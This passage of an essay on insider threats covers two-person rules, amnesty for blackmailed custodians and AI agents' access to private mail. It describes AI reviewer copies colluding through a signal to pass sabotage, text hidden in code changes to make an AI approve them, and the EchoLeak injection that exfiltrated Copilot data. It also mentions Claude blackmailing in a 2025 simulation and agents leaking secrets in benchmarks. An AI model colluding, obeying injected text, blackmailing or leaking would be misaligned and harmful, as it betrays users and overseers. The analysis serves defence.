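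Colleagues can also keep quiet out of loyalty or convenience. Sharif Mobley worked at five US nuclear power plants between 2002 and 2008 and told fellow union members to "look out" if a holy war came. Apparently none of them reported it, although the rules required them to report suspicious behavior. Yemen later arrested Mobley over alleged links to al-Qaeda. Bunn and Sagan also cite a study of computer sabotage by insiders, in which 97% of the saboteurs had already worried supervisors or coworkers. Hindsight probably inflates that figure, because many people who worry their coworkers never sabotage anything.

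### Collusion

Many security planners give little thought to insiders working together. In a survey described by Bunn and Sagan, most nuclear security experts considered the threat from a single malicious insider highly credible, but none said the same of a group. Yet conspiracies made up about 10% of the crimes in one database of insider cases. In 1998 a group at a Russian nuclear weapons facility tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, possibly enough for a bomb.

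Some experimental evidence suggests that pairs can be easier to corrupt than individuals. In *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011), 192 participants played a bribery game over ten rounds. A briber could send money to an official, who could reject it, keep it and do nothing, or return the favor at the public's expense. In some versions, two officials decided together. If they disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute, and if they still disagreed, the corrupt deal failed.

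Each official in a pair therefore had a veto. Yet corrupt deals succeeded 47% of the time when both officials received the full bribe and 42% when they shared it, compared with 25% for single officials. If the officials had decided independently and the bribers had behaved as before, the rate should have fallen, possibly to as low as 6%. Schikora's analysis of the pairs' messages suggests that they were better than single officials at working out that steady cooperation with the briber would be profitable.

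This is limited evidence about blackmail, because the officials kept the same partners for all ten rounds, the stakes were small, and nobody could report anyone. A blackmailed custodian would also find it harder than a bribed one to raise the subject with a colleague, since doing so might mean revealing the secret. Results for bribery itself are mixed. *Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) found that putting two people on the briber's side made no difference in a single round but reduced bribes when the game was repeated. The experiments do give an employer some reason to change pairs often, since Abbink (2004) found less bribery in a similar game when officials and bribers kept changing partners.

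Careful screening doesn't prevent collusion either. In 2014 an Air Force investigation implicated about half of the missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in cheating on proficiency tests or knowing about it. The officers worked under the nuclear two-person rule and had to be certified as reliable. Cheating on a test is far less serious than helping a blackmailer, but the case shows how quickly a shared habit can undermine the assumption that two people will act independently.

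A blackmailer can also create the correlation by threatening both people at once. The vault at Northern Bank in Belfast could be opened only by two managers together. In December 2004 thieves took the families of two managers hostage and made the men help them steal about £26 million. Prosecutors later charged one manager with taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him. The gang threatened violence, but a blackmailer who knew a secret about each person could use the same method. The thieves knew in advance whose help they needed, and they approached both managers before either could warn anyone. If the bank had chosen the pair at the last moment from a larger group, the gang would have had to take many more hostages.

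### Emergencies and administrators

Any organization that uses a two-person rule has to decide whether one person may act alone in an emergency when the second is absent. The Air Force's 2013 instruction allowed exceptions for an immediate threat to people's safety or a weapon's security, but did not count war plan exercises as emergencies, according to The President and the Bomb's *USAF, Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)*. Without that limit, an insider could get around the rule by waiting for an exercise or arranging one.

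Exceptions tend to become routine. Røstad and Edsberg (2006) studied access to electronic patient records at Norwegian hospitals, where staff could override the normal limits if they gave a reason. In one month, staff used the override on more than half of the patients whose records they opened. Most of these uses were probably legitimate, which made an illegitimate one very hard to spot.

Predictable exceptions are especially useful to insiders. Matthew Bunn once visited a Russian institute that had two radiation detectors in the corridor outside its vault. Work in the building next door set off the more sensitive one every Thursday, so the staff turned it off on Thursdays. Anyone planning to steal uranium would have known to do it then. An emergency override of a two-person rule should immediately alert people outside the team, and someone with no stake in the matter should review every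 use.

A single administrator may also be able to change the rule itself. Route Fifty's *Can the two-man rule foil insider threats?* (2013) describes system administrators as people who can access and change almost anything. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, lets companies require a second approval for changes, but the classic version of this rule exempts repository administrators by default. A blackmailer who found such an administrator would need no one else, and the 26% in the earlier example would go back up to as much as 64%. Changes to the rule, the list of approvers and the logs should therefore also need two people.

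Administrators can also have less obvious powers. Robert Hanssen, who spied for Moscow from inside the FBI, searched the bureau's database for his own name to see whether anyone was investigating him. In 2024 a contributor known as Jia Tan put a backdoor into XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, after spending more than two years winning the trust of its overworked maintainer. An essential part of the malicious code appeared only in the packaged release files, which Jia Tan had permission to publish, so someone who carefully reviewed the public source code would not have seen it.

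### An AI system as the second person

AI now writes and reviews much of the code at technology companies, so an employer might reasonably consider using it for the second approval. An AI reviewer has no marriage or career for a blackmailer to threaten, can read every line of a long change at any hour, and has no reason to be embarrassed about rejecting a senior engineer's work.

Somebody has to run the AI reviewer, and anyone who can edit its instructions, replace the model or raise the threshold for rejecting a change can affect every approval at once. If one person can do this alone, that person is a more valuable target for blackmail than any human reviewer.

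Copies of one model are also not independent reviewers. Suppose a model wrongly approves 10% of carefully disguised sabotage. Two independent reviewers with the same error rate would let through 1%, but two copies of the model would probably miss many of the same things and could let through close to 10%. The problem is worse if the model also wrote the change, because the reviewer may share the assumption that caused the flaw. Buying the second model from a different company helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on one leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even across companies.

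Copies might also cooperate deliberately. In *AI Control*, Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues (2023) studied how to use a capable model safely if it might be trying to slip hidden flaws into code. One of their methods has another copy of the same model check the work, but they point out that the copies could agree on a signal and let the flaws through. Their remedies include testing whether the reviewer reports flaws it did not help to plant.

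A human attacker can also rehearse against an AI reviewer. Someone with private access to the same model can keep rewriting a harmful change until the model approves it. If each version has an independent 10% chance of passing, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 will pass. Nobody can practice on a human colleague this way without attracting attention. The attacker may also hide text in the change that instructs the AI to approve it.

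An AI reviewer still seems worth having as an additional check, and perhaps it could replace the second human for changes that are easy to reverse. Two humans should have to agree to anything irreversible, such as copying a model's weights out of a secure system. The AI could also have the power to reject such a request, but not to approve it in a human's place.

### Delay and staff

The rule slows work, though often less than its critics fear. Sadowski and colleagues (2018) reported that the median code change at Google took less than four hours to pass review, and that developers spent about three hours a week reviewing. But Google has many reviewers in many time zones and encourages small changes. A team with only two qualified people may have to wait until one returns from vacation.

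Round-the-clock posts are more expensive. A week has 168 hours, so one post takes more than four full-time employees, or about five after allowing for leave and illness. Adding a second person to the post means hiring about five more people, all of whom need training to recognize a forbidden act.

The extra people needed to staff the pairs are also extra targets. If ten custodians can each act alone, and each has a 5% chance of yielding, a blackmailer has a 40% chance of finding at least one who will. Requiring pairs cuts the chance of finding two who will yield to about 9% with ten custodians, but only to 26% if the company doubles the number to 20 to staff the pairs. An employer can get most of the benefit by limiting the rule to a short list of dangerous actions that a fairly small group can cover.

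A second person can also introduce new risks. After a co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and deliberately crashed a Germanwings airliner in 2015, European regulators recommended having two authorized people in the cockpit at all times. German airlines dropped the practice in 2017. They argued that it did not improve safety, partly because swapping people in and out meant opening the secure cockpit door more often.

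## Amnesty and protected reporting for people under pressure

A two-person rule works much better when people report a blackmailer's approach. Amnesty channels encourage these reports, and some also cover people who have already given in. Those people have the most to fear from confessing, because the first favor they did for the blackmailer is now a second secret, more dangerous than the original.

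Clayton Lonetree, a US Marine who guarded the American embassy in Moscow, got into this position in the mid-1980s. He broke the rules by starting an affair with a Soviet woman who worked there, and she introduced him to a KGB officer. The KGB seems to have relied more on affection than on threats, but everything Lonetree handed over made it harder to stop. In December 1986, apparently before anyone suspected him, he confessed to a CIA officer in Vienna. A court-martial sentenced him to 30 years in prison. The sentence was later reduced and he served about nine, but a guard in similar trouble who heard about the original sentence would have had good reason to keep quiet.

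The law rarely excuses people who give in to blackmail. In England and the United States, the defense of duress generally requires a threat of death or serious injury. In *R v Valderrama-Vega* (1985), a cocaine smuggler said he had faced death threats, money troubles and the threat of being exposed as gay. The English Court of Appeal held that the money troubles and threat of exposure could not excuse him by themselves. A custodian blackmailed into copying a model's weights would therefore usually need a promise of leniency.

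What the custodian has to confess depends on when they report:

- **Before any approach**, they only have to disclose the secret.
- **After an approach but before complying**, they report a demand. They haven't helped the blackmailer, though they may have broken a rule in meeting them.
- **After complying**, they have to admit their own misconduct, which may be a crime.

### How lenient an amnesty has to be

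Suppose an offender has a chance *p* of being caught and would then suffer a penalty *s*. The expected penalty for staying silent is *p* × *s*. If the penalty for confessing is slightly lower, confessing becomes the better choice. The offense becomes hardly more attractive, because its expected penalty has barely changed. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, identify two advantages of this scheme. The authorities save the effort of detecting people who report themselves, and those people face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one.

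In the worked example, a custodian who has complied once has a 10% chance of a penalty of 200, so they should confess if the sanction for confessing is just under 20. But the blackmailer may respond to a report by releasing the secret. In the example, that risk adds 10 to the expected loss from reporting, so the sanction has to be below 10.

The position changes again when the blackmailer makes a second demand:

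| The custodian's situation | Expected loss from giving in or staying silent | Expected loss from reporting | Reporting is better if the sanction S is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| First demand received, nothing done yet | 50 | 30 + S | 20 |
| Complied once, no further demand | 40 | 30 + S | 10 |
| Complied once, second demand received | 90 | 30 + S | 60 |

An amnesty has to be most lenient just after a custodian has done the blackmailer a first favor, when the custodian may still hope that the matter is over. Once a second demand arrives, even a fairly severe sanction is better for the custodian than continuing to comply. An employer that wants earlier reports could tell its staff plainly that blackmailers tend to come back with more demands.

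Reporting before complying should always bring better treatment than reporting afterward. An employer that dismissed people for admitting a secret but forgave those who had already helped a blackmailer would be rewarding people for complying before they reported.

A common objection is that amnesty invites misconduct, and the example partly supports it. A sanction just under 10 would halve the expected penalty for an employee who sold access for money and then confessed. An employer could reserve its most lenient terms for people who had been threatened, and require anyone who took money to give it up.

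Amnesty also works only if the custodian sees a real chance of being caught. If the custodian thinks that chance is 2% rather than 10%, the expected loss from staying silent after the first favor falls to 24. The loss from reporting is at least 30, so even complete forgiveness would not make reporting the better choice. People who have got away with something once may well be this optimistic.

The economist Robert Innes showed in 1999 that self-reporting has a further benefit when early action can limit the damage. That benefit could be large for a muted alarm or a stolen password. If the blackmailer already has a complete copy of a model's weights, a report can expose the method and perhaps protect other employees, but it can't get the copy back. A report from someone who holds weights is therefore most valuable before they comply.

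### Bribes paid under pressure

*Why, for a Class of Bribes, the Act of Giving a Bribe* (Basu, 2011) proposed that India should not punish people at all for being coerced into paying "harassment bribes", which are bribes paid to get something they are already entitled to, such as a tax refund. Ideas for India's *Should bribe givers be let off* gives the example of a person in Mumbai who complained that a factory inspector had asked for 5,000 rupees and threatened delays.

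When the law punishes both sides of a bribe, the payer and the official "become partners in crime", as Basu puts it (quoted in niepelt.ch's *Certain Bribe Giving Should Be Treated As Legal*), and both want to hide the evidence. Basu proposed making it legal to pay a harassment bribe but still a crime to take one. The payer could then save the evidence and report the official afterward. Basu expected officials to foresee this and stop asking for bribes.

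Like someone who has paid a bribe, a custodian who has complied with a blackmailer shares an interest in silence with the person who wronged them, and an amnesty can end that shared interest. But someone who reports a bribe may already have the tax refund they paid to get, whereas a blackmailer can still release the secret after the custodian reports.

In a laboratory experiment by Abbink and colleagues (2014), participants playing officials could demand bribes from others who were entitled to a service. Immunity for those who paid could reduce corruption considerably, but it worked less well when they had little to gain from reporting or when officials could retaliate. Blackmailers already have a way to retaliate when they make their first demand, so immunity alone will probably do less against blackmail than against bribery. Earlier self-disclosure would help by making retaliation less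 harmful.

Dreze (2011), in *The bribing game*, pointed out that Basu had not explained how the law would distinguish harassment bribes from other bribes. An amnesty for blackmail victims has the same difficulty, since an employee who sold secrets willingly could claim that someone had forced them. Messages from the blackmailer would help show whether the claim was true. An investigator could also check for unexplained money, although some real victims, such as John Vassall, also take payment.

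India adopted a narrower version of the idea in 2018. Parliament made giving a bribe an offense in its own right but exempted people who were compelled to pay and reported it to the authorities within seven days. The reporting condition seems an improvement because it gives people who have paid a reason to come forward quickly. There seem to be no good public figures on how many have done so.

### How pilots report their own mistakes

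The US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has much better records. It began after a TWA airliner hit a Virginia mountain on December 1, 1974, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

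The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first tried to collect reports itself in 1975. Few people in aviation wanted to confess to the agency that could punish them. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, adds that people in the industry already distrusted the FAA over its handling of an earlier study of near collisions. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which had expertise in aviation and no power to punish pilots, to receive the reports.

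The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current terms. Anyone, including pilots and mechanics, can describe an incident on a form with a detachable strip for their name and contact details. NASA screens the report and may call the reporter with questions. It then date-stamps the strip, returns it as a receipt without keeping a copy, and removes other identifying details from the report. The FAA promises not to seek the reporter's identity or use the report against them.

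The FAA may still learn about the incident in another way and find that the reporter broke a rule. It will then waive any fine or license suspension if the reporter meets these conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person was unqualified.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they learned or should have learned of it.

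The original terms, in force from 1976 to 1979, were more generous. One report filed on time protected everyone involved in the incident, no matter who sent it. Langhorne Bond, then head of the FAA, complained that at least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have broken a rule. According to Eisenbraun, Bond said that immunity had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, while the FAA had completed 324.

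That suggests immunity stopped about a quarter of the cases, which is a serious loss. The abuse was real but probably smaller than Bond believed. A congressman who examined Bond's evidence found that about 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA didn't ask NASA about them within the 45 days allowed. NASA's managers also studied about 3,300 of the FAA's inquiries from 1978 and found that only 175 matched a report, and 21 of those involved deliberate acts or other violations that the immunity never covered.

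Bond wanted to abolish the waiver, and aviation groups warned that people would stop reporting. A compromise kept the waiver but limited it to the person who filed the report, who had to prove they had filed it on time.

Reports kept coming in. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* gives an average of about 400 a month in the early days and 8,841 in 2023. By April 2026 the monthly number was generally above 10,000, and the total had passed 2.3 million. Some of the growth must come from more air traffic, easier online filing and the copies that airlines forward from their own reporting systems, so the figures can't show how much the waiver contributed. They do show that a narrower promise can be enough if people trust it. NASA counts more than 8,150 safety alerts from the system but accepts that nobody can know how many accidents it has prevented.

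The same terms would give a blackmailed custodian little protection. NASA passes reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA with the reporter's name attached, and the waiver doesn't cover deliberate acts. ASRS is a better model for handling mistakes that a blackmailer could exploit, such as sending a file to the wrong person or answering a flattering message from a stranger. An engineer who could report those mistakes safely would be harder to blackmail over them later.

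### Minor offenses by victims

People may also keep quiet about a serious crime against them because they were breaking a lesser rule at the time. In 2021 the US Defense Department introduced its Safe-to-Report policy, which Congress had required, for service members who report a sexual assault. Commanders may not discipline them for minor misconduct connected with the assault, such as underage drinking, breaking a curfew or having a prohibited relationship. The policy does not cover more serious misconduct, and a commander decides whether the misconduct was minor.

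Someone caught in a honeytrap may have a similar worry. They might have failed to report a foreign contact or used a work phone for private messages, and be more afraid of discussing that than of the blackmail itself. An employer loses little by forgiving these lapses.

It is unclear whether the policy has increased reporting. The department estimates that about 20% of service members who were sexually assaulted reported it in 2021 and about 25% in 2023. That rise is consistent with the policy's aim, but the rate was around 30% in 2018, before the policy existed, and the department made other changes in the same period. The commander's discretion may also limit the policy's effect, because a victim can't always predict what a commander will consider minor.

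### Recruits of a foreign power

German law deals directly with people whom a foreign power has pressed into its service. Section 98 of the criminal code makes it a crime to work for a foreign power to obtain or pass on state secrets, or to agree to do so. The usual maximum sentence is five years. Under subsection 2, a court may reduce or waive the punishment if the person voluntarily stops and tells a government office what they know. If the foreign power or its go-between pressed the person into it, the court must not punish them under this section as long as they stop voluntarily and report without delay.

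This is close to what the theory recommends, since only people who acted under pressure are guaranteed the most lenient treatment. The German word for "pressed" seems to cover much more than threats of violence. But the guarantee doesn't cover especially serious cases or the separate crime of treason, which someone may commit by handing over a state secret. It works best for people who report before doing much harm. Germany does not appear to publish figures on how often people have relied on it.

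Under a rule East Germany had in 1968, citizens who had helped hostile organizations abroad could escape punishment by returning, turning themselves in and explaining what they had done. This applied only if their actions had caused no serious consequences and were unlikely to. Someone deciding whether to confess could hardly know whether they met that condition.

Ukraine's exemption from treason charges is narrower. It protects a citizen who has accepted an assignment from a foreign state, but only if they have done nothing to carry it out and voluntarily report both the contact and the assignment. The rule for espionage, an offense that applies to foreigners, is more generous. It can protect someone who has already begun, if stopping and reporting prevented the harm.

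Since the full-scale invasion of 2022, Russian recruiters have often contacted Ukrainians on Telegram with small paid tasks and then asked for more. A Ukrainian who has photographed one military site for a recruiter is probably outside the treason exemption, and the penalty during martial law is 15 years or life in prison, so the recruiter can threaten to report them. Ukraine's security service runs a chatbot that makes it easier for people to report early when Russian agents approach them. There seem to be no public figures on how many people have avoided prosecution through the exemption.

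Palestinian authorities have offered temporary amnesties to people who informed for Israel, some of whom had little choice. In 2014, 43 reservists and former members of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, wrote in a public letter that Israel used information about Palestinians' sexual orientation and health problems to pressure them into collaborating. The Israeli military said it had no record of the specific violations in the letter.

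The Palestinian Authority announced a 45-day amnesty for informers in January 2001, shortly after executing two who had been convicted. Hamas made similar offers in Gaza in 2010 and 2013. In April 2017, after gunmen killed one of its commanders, Hamas gave informers a week to turn themselves in and hanged three convicted men during that week.

The executions should in theory have made the amnesty more attractive by raising the penalty for staying silent. But informers also had to believe the promise of amnesty, and gunmen in Gaza had killed suspected informers without trial in 2012 and 2014. Officials said some people came forward, but no independent count exists. These amnesties are therefore poor evidence of how well a trustworthy offer would work.

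### Charney's office for spies

The psychiatrist David Charney has proposed a National Office for Intelligence Reconciliation to give American spies a permanent way out. He interviewed three spies in prison, Robert Hanssen, Earl Pitts and Brian Regan, for up to two hours a week over a year. *The Challenges and a New Solution*, from NOIR, the organization that promotes the plan, explains his view that spies end up in much the same state of mind whatever their original motive. They fear their handlers, expect no mercy from their own agency, and carry on because they see no alternative.

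Under the plan, spies who turned themselves in would not go to prison. *Building a Better Mole Trap* adds that they would have to help the government work out everything they had given away, and that the government would keep the case secret. They would still pay heavy fines, lose their profits and have their finances monitored for life. Only spies whom investigators had not yet identified would be eligible.

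Former intelligence officials disagree sharply about this plan. In interviews with Stein for *CIA, FBI Traitors Should Be Lured Back With Promise of No Jail*, the former FBI spy catcher Mike Rochford called it "totally absurd", and Kevin Hulbert, formerly of the CIA, compared it to an amnesty for serial killers. An unnamed former official warned that people could get rich from selling secrets and then walk away. Frank Figliuzzi, who once ran FBI counterintelligence, strongly disliked the idea at first but said that Charney had answered nearly all of his objections.

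Confiscation would remove much of the profit that worries the unnamed official, if investigators could find the money. Hulbert's comparison is harder to answer, because some spies have caused people's deaths. The office could exclude those spies, but a spy often doesn't know what happened to the people they betrayed, so they might not risk coming in.

It is also uncertain how many spies want to leave. Charney describes remorse as a normal stage in a spy's life, but Project Slammer, a US government study that began by interviewing 30 imprisoned spies, found that they showed no remorse until after their arrest. It also found that many felt growing stress and stayed because they feared punishment. This suggests that leniency could attract some of them even if they felt little guilt.

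Coerced spies may be the best candidates because, as Charney notes, they may try to escape as soon as they can. The three spies he interviewed are not good examples, since they all volunteered to spy for foreign governments. No government appears to have opened an office like this, so there are no results to judge it by.

### Who receives the report

The person receiving a report needs enough authority to help, but employees are unlikely to confess to someone who decides on their pay or promotion. An outside body could receive the reports, as NASA does in aviation. A company could also pay an independent lawyer to advise the employee in confidence before anything reaches the security team. The lawyer would have to represent the employee because, in the United States, the company normally controls the confidentiality of conversations with its own lawyer and can choose to disclose them to prosecutors.

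Whoever runs the channel will know which employees have secrets and which are already under pressure, so a hostile intelligence service would want to recruit that person. Aldrich Ames was already spying for Moscow in 1985 when he helped the CIA question the KGB defector Vitaly Yurchenko. The channel would need its own two-person rule, and employees should have more than one place to report in case they suspect the person at the first.

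A hostile service could also send in false reports. It might have a willing spy appear loyal by reporting an invented approach, or accuse an honest engineer to get them removed from a project. Investigators should check a report before trusting the reporter more or the accused less. They can still act at once on a reported security weakness, since changing a password does little harm if the report is false.

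### Forgiveness, deadlines and access

An employer can promise not to dismiss or sue someone, but it can't stop a prosecutor from charging them. A company that offers amnesty for criminal conduct needs an agreement with prosecutors first, or must tell employees that it has none.

Even a government can break a promise of amnesty. In 1981 the US Air Force discovered that Christopher Cooke, an officer on a nuclear missile crew, had been in contact with the Soviet embassy. Officials offered to let him leave the service without prosecution if he told them everything and passed a polygraph test. After he had talked, the Air Force charged him anyway. The highest military appeals court dismissed the case in 1982 because the government had to keep its promise, but by then Cooke had spent months in custody. People would have more reason to trust an offer if it stated in writing who is bound by it and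 what would cancel it.

Deadlines encourage people to report while it can still help. But a strict limit, such as the 10 days in aviation or the seven in India, gives anyone who misses it a new reason to stay silent, and a frightened person may easily lose a week. A sliding scale seems better for blackmail. An employer might forgive almost everything reported within three days and gradually less after that, while always treating people who confess late better than people who are caught. A permanent rule is also safer than an occasional amnesty like those in Gaza, because people who expect another amnesty can put off confessing until it comes.

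Restricting the offer to people whom investigators haven't identified, as Charney suggests, stops someone from inventing a blackmailer after being caught. But employees can't tell whether an investigation has begun, so they don't know if they still qualify. The employer could instead accept reports until it tells the person they are under suspicion. Some guilty people would escape punishment by confessing just in time, but others who might have stayed silent would come forward.

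The employer also has to decide what the person may do while it investigates. A good arrangement is to withdraw the dangerous permissions at once and give the person other work at the same pay, with a date for a decision. Leaving their access unchanged would be reckless, because they might still give in. Sending them home without pay would punish them for reporting, and the long suspensions in the clearance system show how harmful waiting can be.

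Colleagues, and perhaps the blackmailer, can infer from even a sympathetic transfer that something has happened. Regularly moving people on and off sensitive duties would make such a transfer less noticeable, and would also break up established pairs under a two-person rule. Investigators may want the person to keep talking to the blackmailer to help identify them. That can be useful, but it is stressful and sometimes dangerous, so the employer shouldn't make it a condition of amnesty.

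### Records that courts can demand

A promise of confidentiality may not survive a court order. Researchers on Boston College's Belfast Project recorded interviews with former members of Northern Irish paramilitary groups and promised to keep them secret until the speakers died. In 2011 the US government subpoenaed some of the recordings at Britain's request. The researchers' court challenges failed, and the police in Northern Ireland received interviews with people who were still alive.

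American judges have disagreed about whether to shield from disclosure the confidential safety reports that airlines collect in their own programs, which run alongside ASRS. In 1997, after a crash near Cali, Colombia, a federal judge in Florida gave an airline's reports limited protection. In 2008, a judge in Kentucky refused similar protection in litigation over a crash at Lexington. Pilots deciding whether to report could not have known which view a court would take.

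In October 2026 the FAA finalized an order protecting information that companies and other outside groups voluntarily share through the U.S. Aviation Safety Team, a partnership between government and industry. According to *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (Ryan, 2026), the information will generally be exempt from public records requests, possibly indefinitely. The order excludes possible crimes, deliberate falsification, reckless conduct and substance abuse, which would include much of what a blackmailed person might have to confess. An exemption from records requests also doesn't necessarily stop a court from ordering disclosure in a lawsuit.

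The most reliable protection is to keep few records that could be demanded later. NASA can't be forced to produce an identification strip that it has already returned. A channel for reporting blackmail has to keep more, because investigators need to know who is under threat and what the blackmailer wants. Destroying records once a lawsuit or investigation has become likely can also be a crime. But staff can leave the secret out of the file from the start and set a routine date for deleting the rest. The employee can keep a signed copy of the amnesty terms, which would prove the promise without describing the secret.

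## Limiting what AI agents can learn from private communications

Leaving a secret out of an amnesty file does little good if an AI agent can read about it in the employee's email. Companies now connect agents to the mailboxes, chats and documents in which employees mention affairs, debts and illnesses. An agent with that access could use a secret for blackmail, as Claude did in Anthropic's 2025 simulation, or pass it to someone else who would.

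A check on outgoing messages can stop an agent from sending a secret to a stranger, but by then the agent has already read it. Most published tests measure what agents disclose, so they are better evidence about leaks to outsiders than about what an agent could use to blackmail its own user.

### How an agent comes to hold a secret

AI agents can learn from private communications most directly through a connected mailbox. According to Microsoft's documentation, its workplace assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, can draw on a user's emails, chats, calendar, meetings and documents, but only on material the user has permission to view. In October 2025 OpenAI gave business customers a similar feature that lets ChatGPT search Slack, SharePoint and Google Drive.

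Restricting an agent to what its user already has permission to open gives incomplete protection, because permissions are often looser than anyone intended. Notes from a personnel investigation may sit unnoticed for years in a folder that the whole company can open, but an agent that searches every folder can find them in seconds. The restriction also doesn't protect people from their own agents, since everyone has permission to open their own mail.

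AI companies use such agents too. In January 2026 OpenAI described one that its staff use to analyze company data. It can search internal Slack messages, Google Docs and Notion pages for background, and it remembers corrections from earlier sessions.

Outsiders can sometimes reach a mailbox through its agent. In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Copilot. An attacker could email an employee a message containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot could send internal data to the attacker. The employee didn't have to click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had not affected any customers.

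If an agent has a memory, what it reads accumulates across tasks. Suppose 20 of the 10,000 messages in a mailbox reveal an affair, and an agent reads 30 messages at random for each task. It has a 6% chance of finding out about the affair in any one task, but a more than 99% chance over 100 tasks. Cutting its reading to five messages per task still leaves a 63% chance over 100 tasks. If the agent also forgets everything when a task ends, it has only a 1% chance of knowing about the affair during any given task. Real agents search for relevant messages instead of reading at random, but limits on reading work much better when the agent has no memory.

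Conversations with an AI agent can also contain secrets. For example, an engineer might ask a chatbot how to end an affair that neither their spouse nor their employer knows about. Microsoft stores Copilot's prompts and answers, and employers can search them or schedule their deletion. In 2025, Anthropic began keeping chats for up to five years if consumers let it train on them, and for 30 days otherwise.

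An agent can also infer a secret that nobody wrote down. A hotel booking, a canceled family dinner and a colleague's day off may each mean nothing, but together they suggest an affair. Someone could use that inference for blackmail even if it is wrong.

### The Character.AI sale

Character.AI, a service where people talk with invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Users had often talked with the same character for weeks or months, and the company stored every exchange, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*. The stored chats then became one of the assets the company could sell.

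Character.AI's planned auction of user data was to include the chats of 2.1 million minors (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). The only publicly named bidder had existed for just a day when the company chose it. Officials said the material included explicit conversations with children (Bell, 2026, *State AGs are trying to stop Character.AI from auctioning off users' chat*). The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale. One of them, Anthony Brown of Maryland, said that children had trusted the chatbots with their "innermost thoughts and deepest fears" (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*).

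In early December the company announced that a buyer had won the auction with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. The sale excludes the accounts and data of users under 18, but the buyer gets other users' data.

No public report links these chats to blackmail. The case shows that a promise of privacy may offer little protection once a company runs out of money, because the people running the sale have to raise what they can for its creditors. An employer can check the finances of the companies that supply its own agents, but it has little control over which chatbots its staff confide in at home.

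### Tests of what agents disclose

In *PrivacyLens*, Shao and colleagues (2024) built 493 scenarios in which an agent had seen something private and then had to write a message or post. Even when instructed to protect privacy, GPT-4 leaked private information in about 26% of cases and Llama 3 70B in about 39%.

*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 246 tasks on working copies of a shopping site, a discussion forum and a code-sharing site. Each agent received a chat or email thread that mixed the information it needed with private facts it didn't, such as a divorce. An agent running GPT-4o revealed some of the unneeded facts in 36.2% of tasks, giving it a privacy score of 63.8%. A model's answers about privacy are a poor guide to what it will do. When the researchers only asked GPT-4o whether sharing those facts would be acceptable, it scored 91.5%.

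Tests published in 2026 are closer to office work. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) simulated company email, chat and meetings. In a typical case, the agent had four items to pass on and four to keep private. Across nine models, the share of cases in which the agent revealed at least one private item ranged from 15.8% to 50.9%. DeepSeek-R1 leaked least but passed on only 53% of what the recipient needed, and models that passed on more of the necessary information generally leaked more. Agents were also more likely to reveal private information when writing to a superior than to a subordinate, which is worrying if the superior is the person an employee most wants to keep a secret from.

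*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 936 tasks across 11 applications, including Gmail, Slack and Google Docs. In one task, a recruiter asked an agent running GPT-6 Astra to update a hiring manager on a candidate, and the agent included a sensitive background-check record. The 12 combinations of model and agent software completed 94% to 99% of their tasks but leaked something in 32.5% to 94.4% of them. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest leak rate, 32.5%, in Claude Code but leaked in 43.6% of tasks in OpenClaw, so the software around the model matters too.

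Those rates are much too high to apply to ordinary work, because Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked. They also ran each task five times. If Opus 5 in Claude Code had been equally likely to leak on every task, the share of tasks with at least one leak would have risen from 32.5% in one run to about 86% over five, but it rose only to 46%. The leaks were concentrated in particular tasks, so an employer could find many of those tasks by testing the agent beforehand.

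The agents were fairly good at protecting information that looks sensitive. On average, they leaked 17.1% of credit card details but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. This is a problem for preventing blackmail, because a hotel booking can reveal an affair, which would give a blackmailer much more leverage than a card number.

### Access limited to the task

An employer can have a program read each request before the agent starts and grant only the permissions the task needs. If the task doesn't require access to a mailbox, the agent can't open it or misuse its contents.

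*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested ways to limit agents' permissions, using requests from an invented company with six departments. Giving each department's agents only the permissions that department might use removed 27.9% of the possible access, weighted by risk. Adding a small AI model that chose permissions for each task raised the reduction to 84.4%, but took away a necessary permission in 21% of tasks. Permission to read email was among the three that the model most often granted unnecessarily. These results come from one researcher's test on 100 requests, so a real company's figures could be quite different.

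Permission to read email is also very broad. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) argues that permissions under OAuth, the usual standard for connecting one application to another, cover types of operation rather than what a particular task requires. An agent that needs one message may get the whole mailbox. Narrower permissions would help, but someone has to decide which data a request in everyday language needs. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) lists this among the unsolved problems.

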